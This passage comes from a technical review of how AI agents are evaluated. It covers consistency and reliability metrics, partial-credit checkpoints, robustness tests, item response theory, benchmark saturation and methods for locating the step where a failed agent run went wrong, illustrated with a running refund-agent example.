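The paper advises developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. Under that rule, developers would trust GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3 but not on FRAMES, although GPT-5 was more accurate and less repeatable than GPT-4o on both. Within-task variance, which the paper also recommends reporting, is the better measure of repeatability. The ICC is suited to judging how well a single run separates easy tasks from hard ones for a given agent.

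The estimated ICC is also too high when each question has few runs. For GPT-5 on Level 3, it was 0.69 with two runs per question and 0.63 with 64. Chance variation in each question's average makes the questions look more different than they are. Subtracting σ_w²/m from the variance of the averages corrects this.

### Actions, order and cost

Two successful runs can still differ in what the agent did and the resources it used. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure these differences with three further scores, each between 0 and 1.

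The first score compares the mix of actions. For each run, it records the share of steps spent on each type of action, such as looking up an order or sending a message. It measures the distance between the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 (in base 2) when the runs have no type of action in common. The second score compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the distance.

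Suppose one run of the refund agent finds the kettle order, reads the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. Another run reads the policy first, then does the rest in the same order. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four steps, so the second score is 0.5.

The third score measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as money, time and model calls. The evaluator divides each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, averages these ratios, and calculates exp(−average). If the ratio is 0.5 for every resource, the score is 0.61. An agent with a low score is hard to budget for even if it always succeeds.

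Anyone reproducing these scores has to choose between two sets of definitions, one in the paper and one in Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page about the same project. The paper defines the action-mix score with the divergence itself, while the web page uses its square root, so a divergence of 0.04 gives a score of 0.96 in the paper and 0.80 on the web page. When comparing actions, the paper's formulas use all runs, but the web page uses only successful ones. For resources, the paper describes a score for successful runs, while the web page includes every run.

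The order score also treats an early difference the same as a late one. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) argue that early differences are often harmless because the agent is still gathering information, whereas late ones suggest that it is still uncertain when it should be finishing. They propose weighting each edit more heavily the later it occurs, for example by 1 + α(i + j), where i and j are the positions in the two runs. With α = 1, replacing the first step counts as 3 and replacing the fourth counts as 9. For the refund agent, a different first lookup would count for much less than giving store credit instead of refunding the card. The weights are a judgement about the task, though, and a wrong early step can matter more if it sends the agent to another customer's account.

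### Two years of models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used these scores in the broadest study of agent consistency described here so far. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times, using one scaffold per benchmark. They set the temperature to 0 except for reasoning models, which don't offer the setting.

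They found that outcome consistency was low for all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their resource use was erratic, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The formula behind the first finding changed after the preprint because four readers spotted a mistake. The original version, which Princeton gives on its web page, divided the variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. For pass-or-fail results, this ratio is always m/(m − 1) unless every run has the same result, so every task with mixed results scored 0. A task that the agent passed in four of five runs scored the same as one it passed in three. The ICML version divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have, which gives a score of (2p̂ − 1)².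 Four passes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

The project's results pages, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Consistency on GAIA*, appear to use the original formula, at least for τ-bench, where every value is a multiple of 1/26. Their outcome scores are still useful if read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

| Range across agents | τ-bench airline (13 agents) | GAIA (12 agents) |
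|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32% to 83% | 20% to 75% |
| Tasks with unanimous runs | 31% to 77% | 52% to 72% |
| Similarity of action mix | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Similarity of action order | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Resource consistency | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

The corrected formula raises the outcome scores somewhat. The lowest τ-bench agent, whose runs all had the same outcome on 31% of tasks, would score between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on how its other tasks split. Removing the bias from having only five runs would lower this to between 0.17 and 0.45. Such an agent has low consistency under either formula.

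The finding about the order of actions is less certain. Runs with different mixes of actions always differ in sequence, but runs with the same mix can also differ in sequence, so there are more ways to lose points on order than on mix. The two scores also use different distance measures, which makes the gap between 0.85 and 0.75 hard to interpret. Comparing each order score with the score for the same actions in random order would show how much of the variation in order is real.

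### Combining the scores

To compare whole agents, Rabanser and colleagues average their scores in two stages. Consistency is the mean of three parts: outcome consistency, the average of the two action scores, and resource consistency. Overall reliability is then

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness measures how well it maintains its accuracy when conditions change. Measured this way, reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA.

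Because R is an average, a large gain in one part of it may raise R only slightly. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of R, so an agent would have to gain 9 points on it to raise R by 1. Two of the three robustness scores also had little room to rise, because they were already close to their maximum for most models. A developer who cares about repeatable refunds should look at outcome consistency directly.

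Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average, because averaging would hide rare disasters. They treat it as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. This score can also hide rare disasters, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes the worst possible harm in the remaining 1% still scores 0.99. Anyone setting a safety requirement should therefore also count the severe violations.

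Faulty tasks distort some of these scores more than others. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives the right answer to a task with a wrong key looks overconfident, so removing the task improves its predictability. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that gives the same right answer to such a task five times is marked wrong five times, which counts as perfect consistency. High outcome consistency is therefore not evidence that the tasks or the grader are sound.

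### Whether capability makes consistency redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency still needs measuring because current agents have not reached perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so better models would make the measurement unnecessary only at that point. Below perfect accuracy, pass@1 limits outcome consistency and pass^5 to a range that can be calculated. Both are lowest when the agent's failures are spread evenly over all tasks, and highest when it always fails some tasks and always passes the rest.

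| pass@1 | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 to 1 | 8% to 60% |
| 80% | 0.36 to 1 | 33% to 80% |
| 90% | 0.64 to 1 | 59% to 90% |
| 95% | 0.81 to 1 | 77% to 95% |
| 99% | 0.96 to 1 | 95% to 99% |

The objection is fair for a benchmark that agents have nearly solved, because outcome consistency has to be high there. But at a 90% success rate, an agent's failures could still be concentrated like A's or scattered like B's.

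Real agents with similar accuracy differ in this way. In Princeton's τ-bench results, one agent with 59.2% accuracy had unanimous runs on 17 of the 26 tasks, while another with 56.2% did on only 9. This is the most striking pair among 13 agents, and with 26 tasks some of the difference could be chance. Across all 13, the correlation between accuracy and the share of unanimous tasks is only about 0.25, partly because weak agents can fail consistently. The least accurate agent, at 32.1%, was unanimous on 18 tasks, more than all but one of the others. On GAIA, the three agents with the highest overall consistency had accuracies of 35%, 20% and 28%.

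### When variation helps

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, which Rabanser and colleagues accept for some uses. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. In such cases, they suggest leaving the action scores out of the average and using them only for diagnosis. It doesn't matter to the shop whether its agent reads the policy before or after finding the order, unless the shop has to audit the conversations, which is easier when the agent follows a standard sequence.

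Variation in outcomes is harder to defend, because a customer with a valid claim gains nothing from an agent that sometimes refuses it. But when someone can notice a failure and try again, agent B is more useful than agent A, because its pass@2 is 0.90 and A's is 0.60. Making B perfectly consistent without raising its pass@1 would remove that advantage. A coding team with good tests might reasonably prefer B. The refund shop could reasonably prefer B only if it could reliably catch wrong refunds before paying them.

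## Breaking a score down by step, condition and difficulty

A developer whose refund agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs knows it needs work, but not where to start. Reading the 60 failed conversations would take hours. An evaluator can narrow the search faster by checking intermediate results, rerunning the tasks with one thing changed, or sorting the tasks by difficulty.

### Success at each step

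Suppose the agent handles 100 refund requests once each. For each request, a program records whether the agent found the right order, verified the customer's identity, computed the right amount and completed the refund. A run counts as passing a step only if it also passed every earlier one.

| Step | Runs that passed | Success rate, given success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | 90 of 100 | 0.90 |
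| Verify identity | 80 of 90 | 0.89 |
| Compute the amount | 44 of 80 | 0.55 |
| Complete the refund | 40 of 44 | 0.91 |

The rates in the last column multiply to 0.40, the overall success rate. The amount is the weak step. Of the 44 runs that reached the final step, completing the refund, 40 succeeded. Raising the amount's rate to 0.90 would lift overall success to about 65%, while a perfect final step would add only 4 points. The difference between the two steps' success rates is too large to blame on chance, since the 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 65% for the amount and 79% to 96% for completing the refund.

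The 65% figure holds only if the final step would go equally well for the runs that now fail earlier. The 44 runs that reached it may have been the simple requests, and the agent may do worse on orders with discounts or partial returns. The developer can check this by supplying the right amount for all 100 requests and running only the final step.

### Partial credit and its limits

Many recent benchmarks check intermediate results, usually called milestones or checkpoints, and combine them into a score. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, uses the simplest formula. It takes the share of checkpoints passed in each task and averages those shares over tasks. The refund agent would score (90 + 80 + 44 + 40) / 400, or 0.635.

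Long tasks are the main reason for giving partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, averages 27 checkpoints per task. With pass/fail scoring, an agent that made no progress would get the same zero as one that did most of the job but missed a final check.

However, partial credit can reward work that helps nobody. An agent that always finds the order and verifies the customer, but never issues a refund, scores 0.50. An agent that handles 40% of requests perfectly and crashes immediately on the rest scores only 0.40, although it is the only one of the two that issues refunds. A run that refunds $540 instead of $54 also scores 0.50, even though doing nothing would have been better for the shop. Evaluators should therefore report full success beside partial credit and give no credit to runs with forbidden side effects. Checkpoints that reward useless work are also easy to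 game.

The size of a partial score depends on how strictly the benchmark grades each checkpoint, so partial scores from benchmarks with different rules aren't comparable. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on collecting and presenting information, divides every checkpoint into smaller checks and reports several scores. Suppose a refund task has one checkpoint for the refund record, with four checks, and one for the message to the customer, with two. If the agent passes three of the refund checks and both message checks, its full success score is 0, its share of fully completed checkpoints is 0.5, and its average fraction per checkpoint is (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875.

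Averaging the checkpoints into one number also discards most of the detail a developer could use. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests agents on cleaning up computers after a break-in, links each of its 280 checkpoints to a named capability and scores finding a problem separately from planning the repair. A developer can then compare the same capability across several scenarios and see whether the agent misses intrusions or finds them but proposes poor remedies.

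### Routes that skip a milestone

The refund table would mislead if an agent could reach a correct refund without passing every step. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask a security question if the customer has already logged in. A program that checks for that question would count the run as a failure at the identity step, even if the refund is correct.

A fixed sequence of checkpoints is safe when a task has only one solution path. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses hacking challenges with a single solution path each, and takes its checkpoints from published solutions. The checkpoints describe results, such as recovering a password, rather than using a particular tool. *OSWorld 2.0* has tasks with several valid routes, so its grader compares the final state with all the checkpoints and ignores their order.

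A final-state check misses steps that leave no trace, so the shop would have to log the order lookup or infer it from the refund. The shop also has to decide whether each milestone is a requirement or just the usual route. Verifying identity is a requirement, even though the customer might do it in several ways, while looking up the order by its number is only one way to find it. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) usefully proposes tying every checklist item to a quotation from the task and to the benchmark's own executable checks, since a step that the designer merely found natural would have no quotation to support it.

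### Changing one condition at a time

A step score locates a failure within the task. To find out what the agent is sensitive to, an evaluator can change one condition, rerun the same tasks and compare the pass rates. Rabanser and colleagues did this in the Princeton study with three kinds of change, using the same ratio for each:

robustness = min(accuracy with the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

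| Score | What changes | Examples from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Fault robustness | Tool calls sometimes fail | A timeout, or a "too many requests" error |
| Environment robustness | Tools and data have a different format | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`; 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |
| Prompt robustness | The instruction has different wording | "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)" |

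Most models scored close to 1 for faults and altered interfaces, especially on τ-bench. Scores for rewording varied much more between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, the benchmark of factual questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on τ-bench because a misread request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps compound the error.

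The fault scores may be high partly because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector makes 20% of tool calls fail, but then retries each failed call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments followed this code, an error reached the agent on only about 2% of calls, and a ten-call run had about a 19% chance of containing at least one. The interface changes were also fairly mild, because the agent received the new tool definitions along with the new names. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

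The rewording test has a different weakness, because some of the lost accuracy could come from rewordings that dropped a detail. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. It was told to preserve all the information, but the only checks Rabanser and colleagues describe removed formatting debris and very short texts. An evaluator should have someone read the versions the agent failed before attributing those failures to the agent.

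### What the capped ratio hides

Capping the ratio at 1 keeps every score between 0 and 1 but hides gains. If the refund agent passes 60% of requests in their original wording and 66% in a new wording, the uncapped ratio is 1.10 and the capped score is 1. The developer would want to know about this improvement because it suggests the original instruction was unclear.

The cap also makes unaffected agents look slightly fragile. Suppose a change has no effect, but the uncapped ratio varies by chance around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The cap lowers ratios above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average score is about 0.96. A developer could mistake the 0.04 shortfall for a real weakness.

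A ratio also hides the size of the loss. Drops from 80% to 64% and from 20% to 16% both give a ratio of 0.80, but the first agent fails 16 more requests in every 100 and the second only 4 more. It is better to report both pass rates, their paired difference and an interval. The paired results also show whether a change hurt some tasks and helped others, which an unchanged average would hide.

### Violations by type and severity

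Evaluators can also sort failures by what the agent did wrong. Rabanser and colleagues checked τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation: making changes the customer had not authorised, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and letting a customer persuade the agent to break policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models committed far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare.

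This breakdown needs full conversation transcripts as well as outcomes, because GPT-4o read the transcripts to judge the violations. The counts therefore include GPT-4o's mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

Severity labels need checking too. For the harm score, GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, with instructions that defined 6 to 8 as high severity and gave exposed personal data as an example. The scoring formula then counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with half the weight of a high-severity error. A shop that considers a data leak serious should set its own thresholds. It should also rank repairs by both harm and frequency, since many small overcharges may matter less than sending one customer's details to a stranger.

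### Difficulty and discrimination

Two agents can get the same score even though one makes careless errors on easy tasks and the other fails only hard ones. The simplest check is to group tasks by the share of earlier agents that passed them, then compare pass rates within each group.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates difficulty and ability together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version in which the probability of passing a task is

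P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − d)))

Here t is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which controls how quickly the probability P rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, P is 0.73 when a = 1 and 0.88 when a = 2.

The information that a task gives about an agent's ability is

a² P(1 − P)

With a = 1, a task that the agent passes half the time gives 0.25 units of information, while one it passes 95% of the time gives less than 0.05. A task with a = 2 gives four times as much information at the same pass rate. Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred tasks at 0.25 each give a total of 25 and a standard error of about 0.2 on the ability scale.

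A task's estimated difficulty can reflect more than how hard the work is. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted a simpler model, with the same discrimination for every task, to results from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. They point out that the difficulty estimate is also affected by impossible tasks, overly strict graders and solutions that models already know. A broken refund task can therefore get the highest difficulty estimate in the set.

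Krsteski and Meyer also predicted difficulty from task descriptions and looked for large gaps between prediction and result. An unexpectedly hard task may be impossible, and an unexpectedly easy one may have leaked into training data. The correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was only 0.40, or 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, so bad predictions will cause many of the gaps. The gaps are useful for choosing which tasks to inspect, but not for removing tasks automatically.

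The model needs results from many agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, split the language models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 prompts that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Few companies have tested enough agents on their own tasks to estimate discrimination well, so grouping by pass rate is often more sensible.

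### Running fewer tasks

If tasks of medium difficulty give the most information, an evaluator might save money by running only those. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this on eight benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. On seven of them, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of agents well. When the new agents used a scaffold absent from the earlier data, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93.

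Absolute scores were harder to predict. Even when Ndzomga chose the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of variation in full scores that the smaller sets could predict fell from 0.90 to 0.65 with a new scaffold. A shop could use a smaller set to compare versions of its agent, but not to estimate what share of customers will get a correct refund.

The method failed on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range of difficulty. The method also requires about five to ten agents to run the full benchmark first, and evaluators have to select tasks again when much stronger agents arrive, because tasks that were in the middle range become easy.

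The good rankings are only partly due to choosing the right tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the benchmark with the most agents, random sets of the same size had an average rank correlation of 0.98, the same as the middle-difficulty set. Selection helped more on CoreBench Hard, where the selected set contained only about 15 tasks and had a correlation of 0.90, against 0.78 for random sets. The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the full score includes the same runs as the reduced score, so luck on the selected tasks raises or lowers both. Even when the correlation across weak and strong agents together is high, the best agents can be ranked in the wrong order.

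*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also tries to recover the full score, using a richer model. The model gives each task a minimum pass probability, to allow for lucky successes, and a maximum, for tasks that even excellent agents sometimes fail. It also learns from summaries of earlier agents' trajectories. Using 10% of the tasks from four versions of SWE-bench, it estimated scores with an average error of 4.1 points and ranked about 94% of pairs of agents correctly. That is accurate enough to weed out weak agents, but the error is larger than most differences between leading ones.

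### When a benchmark stops separating agents

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that pass/fail scoring is often the problem, although people usually assume that the tasks have become too easy. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, and no pair differed significantly, even though the ten together had solved only 91% of the tasks.

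Grading errors were larger than the gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches (10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 agents). Correcting the results cut the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 agents to five, so better grading did help separate the top agents from the rest. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

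Pass/fail scoring also ignores everything beyond the pass mark. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the official contest scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong, Zhan and Hu counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, the top ten became one group, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant. Adding credit for results above the pass mark restored the groups, but partial credit below it didn't. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every problem.

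They propose scoring the measured quantity on a logarithmic scale:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the work passes an acceptance check and 0 otherwise. J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. Suppose J is a program's speedup, the baseline is 1 and the expert result is 4. An agent that achieves a speedup of 2 scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that achieves a speedup of 8 scores 1.5. The cap at 3 stops one task from dominating the average.

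Some pass/fail tests already measure performance in more detail than they report. In 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the test measures a quantity such as running time, compares it with a threshold and discards the number. Dong, Zhan and Hu kept the numbers for 13 of these tasks and found that three models with tied pass rates differed greatly on some of them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 made a program 10.9 times faster, while the other two models made it 1.3 times faster. With three runs per task, these results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best overall.

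Graded scores don't help everywhere. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail results separated the top models better than the proposed score did. Many tasks have no quantity to grade. Dong, Zhan and Hu found none in samples of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 30 OSWorld-Verified tasks and 20 τ²-bench tasks. The kettle refund has none either, because the outcome can't improve once $54 has reached the right card. If two agents both achieve that nearly every time, the shop can compare their cost or speed, or write harder requests.

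### Small subgroups and many comparisons

Every breakdown leaves fewer runs in each group, and a developer who looks at enough groups will find a striking difference by chance. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 code repositories. The top four agents scored between 64.2% and 67.1% overall. Across ten classes of flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 led three, GPT-6 Astra three, Gemini 4 Argon two and Muse Wonder one, and Opus and Muse Wonder tied on the other. *CWE-bench* concludes that no single agent is best across the classes.

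Four equally good agents would produce much the same pattern, since each would lead two or three of the ten classes on average. The classes contain only 17 to 40 tasks. Opus's score on a class of 25 has a standard error of about 8 points, even with four attempts per task, judging by how much its results vary between tasks. The agents may have different strengths, but the changes of leader between classes are weak evidence of that.

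Testing each difference for significance doesn't solve the problem unless the test corrects for the number of comparisons. If a shop compares two equally good versions of its agent on ten kinds of request, using independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one false difference.

The Holm correction is a simple remedy. The evaluator sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each difference would be if the versions were equally good, from smallest to largest. For ten comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that fails and counts only the differences before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03 and seven larger ones, only the first difference counts, because 0.02 is above 0.05/9.

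The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator could have made. Dong, Zhan and Hu sorted agents into groups by going down the ranking and comparing each agent with the leader of the current group. Holm's method, applied only to those comparisons, wrongly split ten equal agents in 11% to 24% of simulations, because each leader ranked high partly by luck. They instead considered all pairs at once and compared each observed difference with the largest differences that arose when they shuffled the agents' names within each task. This reduced false splits to between 3% and 6%.

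A practical approach for developers is to choose a few important subgroups in advance and test any other surprising difference on new tasks. If the refund agent passes 60% of all requests but only 8 of 20 about gift cards, the 95% interval for the gift-card pass rate runs from 22% to 61%, which includes the overall rate. The shop should test the agent on more gift-card requests before rebuilding that part of it.

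## Finding where a failed run went wrong

A step-by-step breakdown can show the shop that its refund agent often gets the amount wrong, but not why. To find out, someone has to examine individual failures. Suppose the cracked kettle cost $45 plus $9 postage, and the agent refunded $45 instead of $54. At step 3, it looked up the order and received a reply listing both charges. At step 4, it recorded the customer's payment as $45. It calculated the refund at step 6, issued it at step 7 and told the customer at step 8.

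A developer can investigate the failure in four stages:

| Stage | Question | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out the grader and the environment | Was the verdict right, and could the agent have done the task? | The policy refunds postage, and the database was working |
| Label the failure | What kind of mistake was it? | The agent misread the order |
| Locate the step | Where did the mistake enter the run? | Step 4 |
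| Confirm the cause | Does correcting that step raise the success rate? | Correct step 4 and let the agent finish, many times |

Skipping the first stage can lead a developer to blame the agent for a faulty test. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed the same 12 tasks whose reference patches changed ten lines or fewer in a single file. The paper compared the best agents' patches with the reference patches and concluded that in 10 of the 12, the agents had misjudged where or how much to change the code, often by treating a symptom instead of its cause. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many faulty tests, so someone would have to check the tests for these 12 tasks before accepting that explanation.

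Environment faults can be common too. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planned 5,040 runs of command-line agents on Terminal-Bench, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure problems. They excluded those runs from their analysis of agent errors.

### Building and testing a failure taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined failure types. To build one, researchers read a sample of failed runs, describe each failure in their own words, group similar descriptions into types, and write a definition for each type. Two people then label new runs independently and measure their agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa. Where they disagree, they revise the definitions and label another set of new runs.

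The best-known example is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as system design issues (such as violating the task's instructions), misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input), and poor verification of results. Its dataset contains 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

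A language model can apply the labels once people have agreed on the definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's model annotator matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most runs.

Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed command-line runs using nine error types. Kappas between the two annotators ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both reviewed the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their labels more similar. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, a judge's reasoning similarly changed annotators' verdicts.

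### What the two taxonomies distinguish

Variants of the kettle failure show the difference between the taxonomies.

| What went wrong | Nearest MAST mode | Nearest type in the command-line study |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot the policy's rule about postage | Disobeying the task specification | Specification neglect |
| The agent misread the order record | No close match, unless a later check also missed the mistake | Output misreading |
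| A second agent said to include postage, and the refund agent ignored it | Ignoring another agent's input | Ignored signal, without recording that it came from another agent |

MAST is more useful for finding where cooperation between agents broke down, while the command-line taxonomy is more useful for deciding whether an agent needs better information or has to use its information better. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the failures to ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting available information, 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mainly to obstacles in the environment. The most common type of failure, at 30.7%, was acting on a false premise.

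In one such case, an agent received the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator is missing. The agent assumed it lacked permission to create the required folder and created it somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues count this as misuse of available information, although arguably the agent didn't know what the message meant. A developer should read a few examples of each type of failure before choosing a repair.

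Comparing failure profiles between different kinds of system is also risky. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Similarly, a single agent cannot ignore another agent's input, so its lower rate of coordination failures doesn't show that it is better.

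Models are much worse at identifying the type of error than at identifying the agent responsible. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026), six commercial models were tested on a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. They had F1 scores of 42% to 56% for identifying the faulty agent, but only 5% to 15% for the error type, where random guessing scored 9%. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models given the same final response and correct answer also disagreed about detailed causes. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of a model's labels before relying on how often each label appears.

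### The decisive step

The usual target of a search is the *decisive step*, the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. One way to make this precise is to ask what would have happened without the error:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would turn the failure into a success

Correcting step 4, 6 or 7 would produce the right refund for the kettle. Step 4 is decisive because it is the earliest. The refund itself went wrong at step 7, but a developer who looked only there might add a check on refunds without fixing the misreading at step 4.

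Agents recover from many errors, so the decisive error may not be the first one. Zhao and colleagues found at least one corrected error in 71% of successful runs. In failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the lock-in point, after which they saw no successful recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

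One agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. A developer who started from that message would have to trace the problem back 21 steps.

### Searching the log

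*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The benchmark's three basic methods use a language model to search each log:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the error.
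- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

Each method has its own weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once can easily miss a detail if the log is long. A model that reads step by step stops too early if it wrongly flags a step. Binary search on a 52-step log takes about six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, the model finds the correct step in only 26% of logs (0.8⁶).

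In 2025, even the best reasoning models located the decisive step less than 15% of the time, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Do, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has since retested the basic methods alongside newer ones. The table gives the share of decisive steps that each method found without seeing the correct answer to the task. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 52.

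| Method | Model | Trained on step labels | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | GPT-4o | No | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | No | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Binary search | GPT-4o | No | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-4o | No | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| StepFinder | Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| OAT | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | No | 47.6% | 34.5% |

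ErrorProbe uses one model to propose a diagnosis and another to check it. StepFinder learns from runs with deliberately inserted errors. OAT, by Yeh and colleagues, uses a model's internal representations to learn what successful runs look like, then flags steps that deviate. Because OAT is designed to flag several steps, a test that scores a single guess may understate its performance.

SOAP, from Do and colleagues, learns from failed runs that aren't labeled with the step that caused the failure. It gives every step a suspicion score based on how poorly the step fits patterns common to most steps. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on, because an error's consequences are often easier to spot than the error itself. This adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short logs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones.

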